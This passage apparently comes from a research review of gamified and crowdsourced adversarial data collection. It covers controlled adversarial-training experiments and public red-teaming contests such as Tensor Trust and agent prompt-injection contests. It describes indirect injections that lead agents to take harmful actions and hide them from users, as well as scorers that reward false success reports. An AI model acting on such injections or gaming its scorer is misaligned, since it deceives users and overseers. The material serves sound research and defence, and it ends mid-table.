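A simulator tracks every car's position, so a player can't falsely claim to have caused a crash. But if a player asks how many windows a building in a photograph has and marks the AI's answer wrong, somebody has to count the windows. In *Gamified crowd-sourcing of high-quality data for visual fine-tuning*, Yadav, Tomar and colleagues (2024) checked the players to avoid having to check every claim.

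Gamified adversarial prompting is a game that runs inside the messaging app Telegram. In each session, a player sees ten photographs, with up to 120 seconds per photograph. The player asks a question about the photograph, reads the model's answer and marks it correct or wrong. The player can ask another question after a correct answer, but marking an answer wrong moves the game to the next photograph.

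Five of the ten photographs are checks, and players don't know which five. The team chose 1,000 simple images for the checks, each with no more than two objects, and confirmed by hand that the model could describe them completely and without error. When a player asks about a check image, the software sometimes secretly instructs the model to make a small mistake. The team therefore knows, with few exceptions, whether the answer is right. The player earns 20 points for marking a deliberately wrong answer as wrong. Players earn no points on the other five photographs, which are more complex, because nobody yet knows whether the model's answers about them are right.

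Yadav and colleagues use a player's record on the check images to decide whether to trust their claims about the complex ones. Let t be the share of check answers that the software falsifies, h the share of falsified answers that the player marks wrong, and f the share of unaltered check answers that the player marks wrong. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an answer is wrong when the player marks it wrong is roughly

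h × t / [h × t + f × (1 − t)]

They keep the player's questions about complex photographs if this number exceeds 0.8. With half of the check answers falsified, three players might score as follows:

| Player | Falsified answers marked wrong (h) | Unaltered answers marked wrong (f) | Probability | Questions kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 10% | 0.90 | Yes |
| Suspicious | 90% | 30% | 0.75 | No |
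| Marks everything wrong | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | No |

The third player would still earn about 50 points per session from the five check images. A player who keeps asking until a falsified answer appears could earn close to 100. The points discourage careless play, but the filter is needed to keep its results out of the data.

The calculation assumes that a player's "wrong" marks are as trustworthy on complex photographs as on check images. They may not be, even if the player is equally careful with both, because the probability that a marked answer is a real failure depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose the model errs on 20% of questions about complex photographs. Out of 100 answers, the careful player correctly marks 18 of the 20 errors as wrong and incorrectly marks 8 of the 80 good answers as wrong. Only 18 of the 26 marked answers, or 69%, are real failures, compared with the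 formula's estimate of 90% for this player. Complex photographs are also harder for people to read, which would lower the figure further.

Players might also learn to recognise the check images, which are visibly simpler, and stop taking care with the rest. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge this and say that manual inspection found no sign of it. Their game also makes the two sets more alike over time, because a complex photograph becomes a check image once it has produced more than ten useful questions and the model has trained on them.

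The game attracted more than 50,000 participants within weeks, helped by cash prizes of $150 and the promise of cryptocurrency. But about 70% of accounts showed no weekly activity, and the team suspects that many belonged to bots waiting for a payout. If 50,000 is the number of accounts, only about 15,000 were active in a typical week. Players' accuracy on the check images also varied widely. For about 35% of players, at least 90% of their "wrong" marks were justified, while for about 26%, at most 10% were. Yadav and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the difficulty was well balanced. It could equally mean that many players weren't trying, which would make the filter more important than the number of players.

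Talmor and colleagues used a similar check on the people who voted on questions in their commonsense game. In 10% of votes, the voter unknowingly received a question that experts had already answered. The researchers then kept only questions from players who got at least 60% of these right and had fewer than 30% of their own questions rejected, which left about one player in seven. Hidden checks could also help with driving scenes. For example, a platform could mix in scenes with impossible physics to see whether reviewers notice.

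### What training on the questions did

To test whether their questions were useful, Yadav and colleagues sampled 3,683 that had passed the filter. Their own labelling staff wrote the correct answers, and another language model tidied them. The players had supplied only the questions, so a player's mistake about the answer could not enter the training data directly. The team used 2,683 questions to retrain MiniCPM, the model that players had faced, and kept 1,000 for testing. They also retrained two versions of another model, Qwen2-VL, which had not been in the game. A GPT-4 model graded the answers from 0 to 1, and the team then ran each model on ten existing benchmarks:

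| Model | Score on the game's test questions | Other benchmarks: improved | Worsened | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM, the target system | 0.147 to 0.477 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL, 2 billion parameters | 0.169 to 0.285 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 0.207 to 0.250 | 7 | 2 | 1 |

The paper reports its main result as 0.477 in the abstract and results table, but as 0.447 in the discussion of the results. The 0.447 figure matches the stated gain of 0.300. Either figure is a large improvement, and GPT-4V, a much larger model, scored only 0.637 on the same questions without retraining.

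The way the team chose the questions almost guaranteed part of the gain. They selected questions because players had marked MiniCPM's answers wrong, so its starting score had to be low. Its answers also vary from one attempt to the next, so some failures would disappear if someone asked again. The Qwen models are a useful comparison because players weren't searching for their mistakes. These models also started with low scores, which suggests the questions were generally difficult, but they improved much less. MiniCPM may therefore have learned something specific to its own weaknesses, though the models also differ in size and earlier training.

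Results on the other benchmarks only partly support the paper's claim of better generalisation. MiniCPM's gains were mostly small, such as from 72.4 to 73.1 on a test of reading text in images. Its score on LLaVA Bench, which tests answers to open-ended questions about images, fell from 87.9 to 82.2, while both Qwen models gained more than five points. All three models got slightly worse on RealWorldQA, a test of understanding everyday scenes.

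The experiment also lacks the comparison developers would most want, a model retrained on 2,683 ordinary questions about the same photographs with equally careful answers. Without it, we can't tell whether the questions helped because players had designed them to be hard or because staff had answered them well. Five of the paper's six authors work for Fraction AI, the company behind the platform, so they had a commercial interest in a good result. An independent repetition that included this comparison would be stronger evidence.

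### Paying for the cases the developer needs

Bonus points are one way to lead players to situations they would otherwise ignore, such as low sun on a wet road. None of these checks does that.

In their commonsense game, Talmor and colleagues drew each question's topic at random from 1,875 common concepts, such as "playing card" or "January". They paired it with one of 33 phrases that called for a certain kind of reasoning, such as "larger than", "because" or "almost never". Players earned a bonus for using these words only if the model answered the question incorrectly.

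Players mostly followed the suggestions. In the final dataset, 98.3% of questions used the suggested topic and 85.6% used the suggested phrase. No topic appeared in more than 0.2% of questions, and no phrase in more than about 6%. Every player saw suggestions and could earn the bonus, so the effect of the points can't be separated from the effect of seeing a suggestion.

The bonus did less to control why the questions were hard. The team wanted to test common sense, but when they examined 110 questions, about a quarter depended on obscure facts, such as whether there is a place called Independence in both California and Utah. Players had learned to use the required words and beat the model with trivia. The team also searched the web for every question and removed 421 that closely matched text online, since players could look up a strange fact and rephrase it.

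A driving game could offer bonuses in the same way for low sun, roadworks or a pedestrian using a wheelchair. The software can easily check that these features are present in a scene, but it also needs to check that they contributed to the failure. Otherwise a player could put a wheelchair user on the far pavement, cause a crash with a lorry and still collect the bonus. The game could run the scene again without the rewarded feature and award the bonus only if the failure disappears.

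### Shared environments for language-model agents

People can contribute whole training environments for language-model agents. Since 2025, outside developers have been able to publish them on the Environments Hub, which the AI company Prime Intellect runs. An environment usually gives the agent a task and includes a program that scores its attempts.

A contributed environment is harder to check than a contributed question, and mistakes in it can do more damage. A wrong answer spoils one training example, but a fault in a scoring program can affect every attempt the agent makes. If the program rewards an agent for reporting that a payment went through, and doesn't check the account, training teaches the agent to report success whether or not the payment was made. A reviewer would have to try to cheat the scorer as well as solve the task. Some contributors may only want to teach agents a skill.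 Their environments count as adversarial collection only if they set out to find tasks on which a particular agent fails.

### From a collection to a safer car

The prototypes show that thousands of people will look for an AI system's mistakes, and that a developer can filter their claims efficiently enough to produce a training set. A model trained on driving data from a game can also steer a small physical car. But neither of the two strongest training results shows that player-made failures improve a machine that could hurt someone, because the model car learned from ordinary lane driving and MiniCPM learned from adversarial questions about photographs.

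To retrain a pedestrian detector on the street game's footage, a developer would label each disguised player as a pedestrian, including the ones under traffic cones. The detector might then find more disguised people, but it might also mistake ordinary traffic cones for people. The developer would still need to measure both effects on people who are not trying to hide and on roads where nobody is playing. They would then need to repeat the test with the whole car, since lidar may already detect the people the camera misses.

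No driving or robotics company appears to have reported training a system on player-made cases. Companies may do so privately, and they have little reason to publish their training data. But without a published comparison, the argument that such games can make cars or robots safer rests on results from other kinds of systems.

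## Controlled experiments on training with human-made hard cases

The study of gamified adversarial prompting had no comparison with ordinary questions, but researchers have run controlled experiments with a simulated robot arm, several language models and a Go program.

If one system trains on human-made hard cases and another trains on the same number of ordinary cases, any difference between them must come from the way people made the hard cases. A comparison system that gets no extra data can't show this, because the hard cases may look useful only because more training helps. The choice of test matters as much, since a system can improve on cases like the ones it trained on while getting worse at everything else.

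These experiments date from 2019 to 2024, and their language models are tiny by 2026 standards. A current system may gain more or less from the same kind of training than those models did.

### People and programs as attackers

In *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2019) had 25 people try to pull objects out of a simulated robot's gripper. The robot's neural network uses an overhead image of the object to estimate how likely a grasp is to succeed at each position and angle, and the robot tries the most promising one. If it lifts the object, the player presses a key to pull the object in one of six directions. The team made the pull strong enough to dislodge a weak grasp but not a firm one.

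The network learns from a score for each attempt, which is 0 if the robot fails to lift the object, 1 if it lifts the object and keeps hold, and 1 − α if the player pulls the object away, where α sets how much the player's success counts. Without a player, a grasp that barely holds the object scores 1, so training doesn't favor a firmer one.

Each player trained a robot on one of five objects for about ten minutes, or 45 attempts. For comparison, the team trained robots against a second network, which learned by trial and error which pulls worked, and with no opponent at all. They then tested every robot on 50 grasps, each followed by a pull in a random direction. The table shows how often the robot still held the object after the pull, averaging the five players for each object:

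| Object | Human opponent | Simulated opponent | No opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 40% | 38% | 4% |
| Stick | 67% | 54% | 18% |
| T-shape | 47% | 54% | 34% |
| Round nut | 46% | 50% | 40% |
| Half-nut | 36% | 38% | 36% |

Robots trained against people did significantly better than robots trained with no opponent, but the gain depended heavily on the object. The bottle and the stick are easy to lift even with a poor grasp, so robots trained without an opponent kept using poor grasps. The nuts have curved areas that give a firm hold, and robots often found these without an opponent.

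Human and simulated opponents did not differ significantly, and both averaged 47% across the five objects. Duan and colleagues had expected people to do better, because a person can see which way an object will slip. This seemed to help with the stick, which comes loose only when pulled along its length. People tried that pull early, while the simulated opponent tried pulls that couldn't work. But almost any pull removed the bottle, so knowing where to pull was no advantage. One player also stopped using the pulls that were difficult for the robot, apparently to help it.

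The experiment therefore shows that training against an opponent helps, but not that a human opponent is better than a simulated one. With only six possible pulls, a program can try them all. People might have a bigger advantage when there are too many choices to try, as when a player designs a whole road junction. Results from a harder version of the task, in which the object, its position and its angle all varied, weakly support this. After 200 attempts against one of the researchers, the robot kept hold of the object in 34% of tests, compared with 22% after training against the simulated opponent. However, this result comes from one expert in one training run, and everything took place in simulation.

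Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023), in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, tested whether a program could learn to attack language systems the way people do. The task was natural language inference, in which a system decides whether a claim follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. An earlier project had collected three rounds of claims that people wrote to fool such systems. Sinha and colleagues used the 16,900 claims from the first round to train a text generator to write similar ones. As the generator writes, a small classifier steers its word choice towards a claim that fits the intended answer.

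They then retrained the target system, BERT-Large, on different collections and tested it on all three rounds of human attacks:

| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claims and round-1 human attacks | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| The same, plus attacks by a word-swapping program | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| The same, plus imitations of ordinary claims | 33.9% | 33.7% | 33.5% |
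| The same, plus imitations of human attacks | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

Guessing among three possible answers is right about a third of the time, so training on the human attacks alone left the system no better than guessing on the later rounds. Adding the imitations raised it clearly above that level. The third row rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that any extra text from the generator would have helped. The gain depended on the generator having learned from human attacks.

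The researchers checked 100 of the imitations by hand and found that the recorded answer was right for 78. A simpler generator, without the steering, got only 39% right, but its claims still raised accuracy on the later rounds to about 40%. Sinha and colleagues find this surprising and don't have an explanation. It is weak support for tolerating wrong answers in a safety-critical system, since 40% accuracy on a three-way question is far from reliable.

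The method could be useful where player cases are scarce. When the team trained the simpler generator on about 1,000 human attacks, accuracy on the later rounds rose to about 36%. With fewer than 500, the gains no longer carried over. However, accuracy on the first round fell below its starting point unless the generator had learned from about 8,000 attacks.

Results on a second task, detecting hate speech, were much weaker. The improvement on later rounds was about as large as the measurement uncertainty. The retrained systems also became less accurate on the ordinary claims they had originally learned from. People had already written the later rounds to fool other models, and nobody attacked the retrained systems themselves, so the experiment can't show whether new attackers would have found them any harder to beat.

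### Hard questions compared with ordinary ones

None of this shows whether hard cases teach a system more than the same number of ordinary cases would. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this directly in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They showed people short Wikipedia passages and asked them to write five questions about each and mark the answers in the text. They randomly assigned the 741 question writers to three groups. One group tried to fool the language model BERT, another a similar model called ELECTRA, and the third wrote ordinary questions with no model to fool. Everyone received $0.75 for five questions, and writers in the first two groups earned another $0.15 for each question their model got wrong.

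Random assignment matters because people who volunteer to attack a model may write different questions from everyone else even without being asked to fool it. The team also kept the passages and the number of questions per passage the same in each comparison. They made three training sets of about 11,300 questions each. One contained only questions that had successfully fooled BERT, another was sampled from all the attempts to fool it, and the third contained ordinary questions.

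The table shows how often RoBERTa, a third model that none of the groups had attacked, gave exactly the right answer after training on each set:

| Test | Ordinary questions | Sample of all attempts | Successful attacks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions other people wrote to fool RoBERTa | 12.8% | 21.3% | 21.9% |
| DROP, also built by fooling models | 24.4% | 38.1% | 34.1% |
| SQuAD, ordinary questions | 66.4% | 65.4% | 60.0% |
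| NewsQA, ordinary questions | 44.0% | 39.5% | 33.8% |
| TriviaQA, ordinary questions | 47.0% | 43.3% | 37.0% |

Training on questions written to fool a model improved its results on other people's adversarial questions but worsened its results on ordinary ones. The pattern was similar for BERT, which did significantly better on 9 of 12 outside tests after training on ordinary questions than after training on questions written to fool it. The difference was more than 10 percentage points on six of those tests.

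Part of the explanation is that players avoided what the model was good at. In samples of 1,130 questions each, 148 ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 successful attacks. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so a question about a date rarely earned the bonus. Players instead wrote more questions that required arithmetic. A system trained on their questions gets extra practice at arithmetic, which DROP tests heavily, but little practice at the dates and names that ordinary questions often ask for. This is the trade-off from the theory, with too much weight on the player distribution. It arose even though every player read the same passages.

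Keeping only the successful attacks made the loss much worse, as the last two columns show. This selection removes even more of the questions that are easy for the model. It may also raise the share of questions with wrong recorded answers, since such a question counts as a successful attack whenever the model answers correctly. The team had other people check only about a fifth of the questions, so some errors probably remained, but they did not measure how much of the loss came from these errors.

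Adding ordinary data did not fully solve the problem. When the team added 23,100 ordinary questions to each training set, RoBERTa still scored 8.4 points lower on SQuAD after training on the set with successful attacks than after training on ordinary questions alone. With the sample of all attempts, the gap was only 1.3 points, and RoBERTa still scored 8.5 points higher on questions written to fool it. A developer who collects player cases should therefore keep the failed attempts too. In a driving game, these would include scenes in which the player tried to cause a crash and the car avoided it.

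Kaushik and colleagues ran a single round, so their players never faced an improved model. Wallace, Williams and colleagues suspected that more rounds would change the result. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), they ran 20 rounds, using a simpler version of the natural language inference task in which a claim either follows from the passage or doesn't.

They also had three groups of writers. One wrote claims without trying to fool a model, another tried to fool a fixed model, and the third tried to fool a model that the team retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 claims per round, or 11,000 in all, about the same ten passages. Other workers checked every claim, and the team kept it only if all three checkers, or at least four of five, agreed on the answer. Writers earned a bonus only for claims that fooled the model and passed this check.

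To test the systems, eight researchers wrote 1,000 new claims about the ten passages without using a model, and the team removed 21 ambiguous ones. For the first four rounds, the system trained on ordinary claims did best. By the twentieth round, the system trained on claims written against the retrained model led with 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people. It made 26% fewer errors than the system trained on ordinary claims, which implies that the latter scored about 79%. The system trained on claims written against the fixed model scored in between, and the differences between all three systems were statistically significant.

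The fixed-model group approximates one very long round, because its players faced the same model for all 11,000 claims. Its result suggests that attacking a model helps even without retraining, and that retraining helps further. Players can reuse the same trick for weeks against a fixed model but have to find new ones when the model improves, and the claims they wrote became grammatically more complex over the rounds.

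Attacks also contained fewer accidental clues to the answer. Wallace and colleagues trained a model to judge claims without seeing the passage, which should be impossible to do well without such clues. It got 75.4% right on ordinary claims but about 70% on either kind of attack. People writing quickly often fall into habits, such as using certain words in false claims, and a model can learn these habits instead of learning to read. Players trying to fool a model have a reason to avoid these habits.

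The advantage also carried over to ALBERT, a model that no player had faced. ALBERT scored 85.8% after training on attacks against the retrained model and 83.1% after training on ordinary claims. Each attack cost about twice as much to collect as an ordinary claim, but Wallace and colleagues still consider the attacks better value.

But the gains did not extend beyond the ten passages. On two established tests using other texts, all three systems scored about the same, and none was noticeably better than the starting model. This makes the result easier to reconcile with that of Kaushik and colleagues. Their outside tests changed the passages, the writers and the style of question at once, whereas the experts in the 20-round experiment wrote new claims about passages on which the system had already trained hundreds of times. The driving equivalent would be to have players build scenes at ten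 junctions and then ask safety engineers to invent new hazards at the same ten. A car that handled those hazards well might still perform no better at other junctions.

### Attacking the system again after training

A fixed test can't show how well a system will perform once people look for its new weaknesses. Another option is to let people attack the retrained system and measure how much effort they need to make it fail. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at the nonprofit Redwood Research did this with a story filter in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). A language model suggests the next sentence of a story, and the filter has to reject any sentence that introduces an injury to a character. The researchers treated a missed injury as a stand-in for a catastrophic failure.

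The team collected attacks in three ways. Contractors first wrote 1,492 examples by hand. The language model GPT-3 then rephrased these to produce 12,514 more. Contractors wrote the last 4,904 with a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the filter's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. To keep the comparison fair, the team removed one ordinary example from the training data for every attack they added, so the filter always trained on 166,210 examples.

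They then measured how long contractors needed to find one new failure:

| How contractors attacked | Original filter | Filter after all training |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

In the main experiment with the tool, the team randomly assigned contractors to a filter each day without telling them which one. Training roughly doubled the effort needed to find a failure, whether or not the contractors had help. The trained filter was still far from safe, since one person with the tool could find a failure in less than half an hour.

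The failures that remained seemed milder. One attack on the original filter clearly implied that a character had lost his only hand. The worst in a sample of attacks on the final filter only hinted, through a scene in the afterlife, that a character's father had died. However, a single researcher rated just ten examples per filter, and team members could still produce attacks with direct injuries by using different tactics from the contractors. The doubling therefore reflects both the filter's strength and its resistance to the contractors' particular tactics.

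Performance on ordinary examples changed little. On 100,033 new examples, of which 2,447 contained injuries, the original and final filters each missed two injuries. They also wrongly rejected a similar share of harmless sentences, 25.5% before training and 24.5% after. The rejection rates are more informative, because two misses are too few to show whether training halved or doubled the miss rate. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the low miss rate to a very strict cut-off, under which the filter rejects any sentence it gives more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury. A story generator can discard a quarter of its harmless sentences, but it would be dangerous for a car to brake for a quarter of harmless shadows.

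Training did not seem to create many new weaknesses either. Examples that got past the final filter got past the earlier ones nearly as often, so most of the weaknesses had been there from the start, but contractors had not found them.

Go is a more severe test because the attacker can be a program that keeps training for as long as its owners can afford. KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program and plays far better than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacking program that beats KataGo by exploiting its weakness in handling groups of stones that form a ring. From December 2022, 0.08% of the practice games in KataGo's official training started from positions containing such rings.

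*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes the first positions as hand-written and modelled on the attacking program's strategy. Training later included other versions found by online players, and the share of such games rose to a few tenths of a percent. In February 2024, the developer added positions from newer attacking programs. The repair used both human and automated cases, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

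The repair worked against the original attacker, which stopped winning. But when researchers trained new attackers against the repaired versions, the weakness reappeared. KataGo plays better when it does more searching before each move, so the table also gives the amount of search:

| Version of KataGo | Search steps per move | Attacker | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repair | 4,096 | Original | 97% |
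| May 2023 | 4,096 | Retrained, ring weakness | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | Retrained, ring weakness | 65% |
| December 2023 | 512 | New, different weakness | 91% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | Retrained, ring weakness | 56% |

The win rates in different rows aren't directly comparable because the attackers had different amounts of training. Even so, a program that should almost never lose, using 65,536 search steps per move, still lost about half its games to an opponent using a variant of a known trick. The 2022 paper had suggested that much more training on such positions might make exploiting KataGo too resource-intensive. The December 2023 version had received more than twice as much of this training as the May version, and the researchers still beat it.

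Tseng and colleagues then tried a stronger defence without human players. Over nine rounds, the attacker and KataGo took turns to train, and KataGo played 18% of its practice games against the latest attacker. After each round, KataGo could usually beat that attacker and still beat all the earlier ones. But an attacker that had not taken part in those rounds won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 search steps per move. Training this attacker took less than 5% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It also exploited a form of the ring weakness.

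The result is striking because such a weakness should be easy to fix in Go. The game has few legal moves, winning is well defined, and playing well against attackers doesn't require playing worse against anyone else. People who see the trick can quickly learn to avoid it in all its forms, but KataGo seems to have learned each variation separately. The attackers were programs that could play far more practice games than any contest entrant, so the test was harsher than one with people. But a human expert copied the attacks and won, so people may be able to exploit a weakness that only a program can find.

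### Why gains carry over in some tests and not in others

In all of these experiments, training improved performance on cases resembling the training data. Results on other cases varied, partly because those cases differed from the training data in different ways. Training helped with new claims about familiar passages, made no difference on claims about unfamiliar texts, and hurt performance on ordinary questions from other sources. In Go, changing only the attacker eliminated most of the improvement.

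As in the theory, the trade-off seems to depend on whether one behaviour can suit both hard and ordinary cases. A firm grasp is better whether or not someone pulls on the object, so the robots trained by Duan and colleagues faced no trade-off. Before any pull, those trained against a human opponent picked up the object in 67% of tests on average, compared with 47% for those trained with none. In question answering, however, practice at arithmetic replaced practice at dates.

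The share of hard cases may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Hard cases made up about 11% of the examples in the story filter's training data, and its ordinary performance held steady. In the question-answering experiment, they made up either all or a third of the data, and ordinary performance fell. But the two experiments also differ in task, model and number of rounds, so this comparison is only suggestive. Within the question-answering experiment, keeping failed attempts protected ordinary performance more than adding ordinary questions did.

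More rounds helped when players had to keep finding different weaknesses, as in the experiment by Wallace and colleagues. Extra rounds helped less in Go, where the attacker kept using small variations on the same weakness. Since more rounds do not guarantee variety, a developer would need to check whether the cases in later rounds are new.

An experiment on driving could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would randomly assign players either to make a simulated car crash or to build ordinary traffic scenes at the same junctions. They would keep every solvable scene, including those the car handled safely. They would then train cars on several mixtures of the two collections and test them in recorded traffic and at junctions no player had used. A new group of players would try to make each car crash without knowing how it had been trained, and the researchers would compare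 how long each car lasted.

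## What public contests reveal about players and their data

Players in a public contest, unlike those in a controlled experiment, choose which systems to attack and for how long. They also copy one another and leave when they lose interest. It is therefore hard to infer causes from contest records, though they are good evidence of how players behave.

The biggest recent contests involve language models and, increasingly, agents that can send emails, make payments or run commands. The AI Village at the hacker conference DEF CON held a Generative Red Team event in 2023. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) count the DEF CON events among several that have together produced millions of hostile exchanges with models. Most of the attacks in the contests below are prompt injections, texts that lead a model to ignore its instructions.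 In an indirect injection, the attacker hides the text in something the agent reads while working, such as an email or a web page.

### Tensor Trust, where players build the environments too

Each player of Tensor Trust owns an imaginary bank account guarded by a language model. The player writes an opening instruction, an access code and a closing instruction. An attacker who doesn't know the code submits a text, which the game inserts between the two instructions, and the attack succeeds only if the model's entire reply is "access granted". Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (*Tensor Trust*, 2023) chose this rule so that nobody has to judge whether an attack worked.

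A successful attacker takes 10% of the defender's balance, or 5% if the defence has no closing instruction. A failed attack earns the defender a small amount. After a break-in, the game locks the account for up to an hour. Attackers usually choose from a list of about ten accounts with similar balances, which presumably stops beginners from facing only the best defences.

Before accepting any defence, the game also confirms that the model grants access when it receives the right code. Without this check, the best defence would be an instruction to refuse everyone, including the owner. The check serves the same purpose as requiring level designers to finish their own levels.

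*What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed the game's complete record from June 2023 to February 2024. The record contains 563,349 attacks, of which 415,644 targeted other players' accounts. The rest were tests of a player's own defence or practice in a sandbox. 3,244 people attacked someone else, and 7.9% of their attacks succeeded. Players saved 118,377 defences, of which 53,974 went into use.

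Each player could read the full text of every attack on their account, along with its result and cost. The designers wanted players to repair their defences and expected them to reuse the attacks, and players did both. Owners who returned within a week of a break-in changed their defence in 78% of cases. The success rate of similar attacks against them then fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to other defenders. In effect, players were running small rounds of adversarial training, although they were rewriting an instruction rather than retraining a model.

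When an attack beat a player, that player also used it against someone else within a week 10.0% of the time, compared with 0.03% for comparable attacks that were circulating at the same moment but had never reached the player. Players rarely copied near misses, in which the model's reply began with "access granted" but continued, so the game scored a failure. Most of these replies look like successes to a reader, but none earned the attacker anything. The scoring rule therefore influences which attacks spread, as well as which ones count.

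In the sample Chen and colleagues analysed, 23.2% of the successful attacks that made the model grant access directly used a text the attacker had previously received. Some of those attackers may have found the text elsewhere, since the timing alone doesn't prove where they got it. Even so, a developer shouldn't count each of the hundreds of thousands of attacks as an independent idea. If texts that differ only in capital letters and spacing are counted as one, the record contains 271,378 distinct texts, about half the number of attacks.

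Researchers test models on a much smaller selection of attacks. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the two cleaned sets in common use. One has 776 attacks that try to make a model say "access granted", and the other has 570 that try to extract the access code or the instructions. Together they contain one attack for every 420 in the full record, which was still incomplete when Toyer and colleagues proposed the sets. Llama-3.1-Instruct, released in 2024, resisted only 25.8% of the first set and 16.7% of the second.

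### Contests with cash prizes

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs a platform called the Arena, where people compete for money by making AI models break their rules. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, report on a contest that Gray Swan held with the UK government's AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios. In one, the agent is a medical clerk, and players try to obtain another patient's records. In another, the agent sells insulin and may not charge more than $35 a vial, and players try to make it sell 1,250 vials at $350 or more.

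Dziemian and colleagues describe a smaller contest from late 2025 with 41 scenarios, all using indirect injection. Players had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from its user. For example, an assistant checking for urgent emails might mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

| | Tensor Trust | 2025 agent contest | Late-2025 injection contest |
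|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 3,244 attackers | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models attacked | Mainly 3 | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | 415,644 on other players | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | About 33,000 | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 7.9% | About 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Prize money | None, only game money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Attacks in the cleaned test sets | 1,346 | 4,700 | 2,679 |

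The success rates cannot be compared across contests, because the models, tasks and definitions of success differ. Even within one contest, the rate depends on what the organisers count. Zou and colleagues report 12.7% for the 2025 contest, almost four times the figure in the table, because they divide successes by user sessions, in which a player may try several times.

In the late-2025 contest, players saw the agent's reply and then decided whether to submit the attempt for judging. They submitted about a quarter of their attempts, and only one in eight of those was judged a success. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and in most scenarios a language model also scored the visible reply. Players lacked either the judgement or the incentive to submit only real successes, so a developer who treated every submission as a success would have collected mostly failed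 attempts.

The 2025 prizes rewarded players for total successes, for speed, and for being the first to break a model. Prizes for being first encourage new ideas, while prizes for total successes also reward players for adapting a working attack to as many scenarios and models as possible. The prize money comes to about $2.80 per success in 2025 and $4.60 in the later contest, excluding the cost of running the models, writing the scenarios and judging the results.

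Unlike Tensor Trust players, Arena players don't build the environment. The organisers decide what the agent is doing, which harmful action counts and, for indirect injections, where the attacker's text goes. This keeps the cases comparable and easy to check, but the data can't reveal a danger the organisers never thought of.

### A few dozen people do most of the work

In the late-2025 contest, the 50 most active players made about 88% of the attempts and had about the same share of successes. They averaged roughly 4,800 attempts each over two or three weeks, or more than 200 a day. The other 414 players averaged about 80 attempts each. Participation in the commonsense question game was even more concentrated among a few players.

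Dziemian and colleagues attribute this influence to a small number of skilled participants. But if the same 50 people made 88% of the attempts and had 88% of the successes, they had the same success rate as everyone else. They may have been more persistent rather than more skilled, although they may have been more skilled and chosen harder targets.

The most widely useful attacks were even more concentrated among a few people. The researchers looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that succeeded in at least three scenarios. One person wrote all 63 successful attacks in the largest group, which covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and 9 models. Each of the next three groups also came from a single person.

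A developer who trains on such data may be training mainly against the habits of a few people, including their languages and cultural assumptions. As a precaution, the developer can limit how many cases each player contributes to the training set. The developer can also split the data by player, so that nobody who wrote test cases also wrote training cases. Otherwise, a model could do well on the test by recognising a familiar author's wording.

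Uneven effort also affects comparisons between models. Attack success rates in the late-2025 contest ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues warn that players could switch freely between models and scenarios, and that these rates don't measure how secure a model is in real use. As precautions, the platform hid the models' names and gave each player a random default model. Most models faced 130 to 160 different people, and models with more attackers did not clearly have higher rates.

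The researchers conclude from this that the differences come from the models. This is probably true of the large gaps, but the number of attackers is a weak check when 50 people do most of the attacking. Two models could each face 150 people while the most active players largely ignore one of them.

### Why successes kept coming at the same rate

For every model in the late-2025 contest, successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to attempts. If players had been using up a small stock of weaknesses, successes should have become rarer. The researchers take the steady success rate as confirmation that even the more robust models remain vulnerable to sustained attack.

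A steady rate of successful attacks could mean that players kept finding new weaknesses or that they repeatedly exploited a few. Nobody retrained the models during the contest, so an attack that worked in the first week could work again in the second. The researchers removed only exact duplicates for the same model and scenario, so players could change one character in a successful attack and have it counted as a new success. For several models, successes came faster after the first few thousand attempts, possibly because players had found a template and were reusing it. To tell which happened, the researchers would need to plot how many different kinds of failure players had found, as discovery curves do.

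A recorded success may also be partly luck, because the contest tested each attack only once. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same model, many failed. Even on the Claude and GPT models, where results were relatively consistent, they could say only that at least half succeeded again. An attack that works half the time is still dangerous, so it belongs in a training set. But a developer who uses these attacks to test a retrained model should run each one several times on both the old and new versions, because some will fail the second time whether or not training helped.

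### Which successes carry over to other models

Dziemian and colleagues ran their 2,679 selected attacks on every model in the contest, with up to nine attacks from each combination of model and scenario. How well an attack carried over depended strongly on which model it had originally beaten:

| Model the attacks originally beat | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
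| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50%, when run again | 44–81% |
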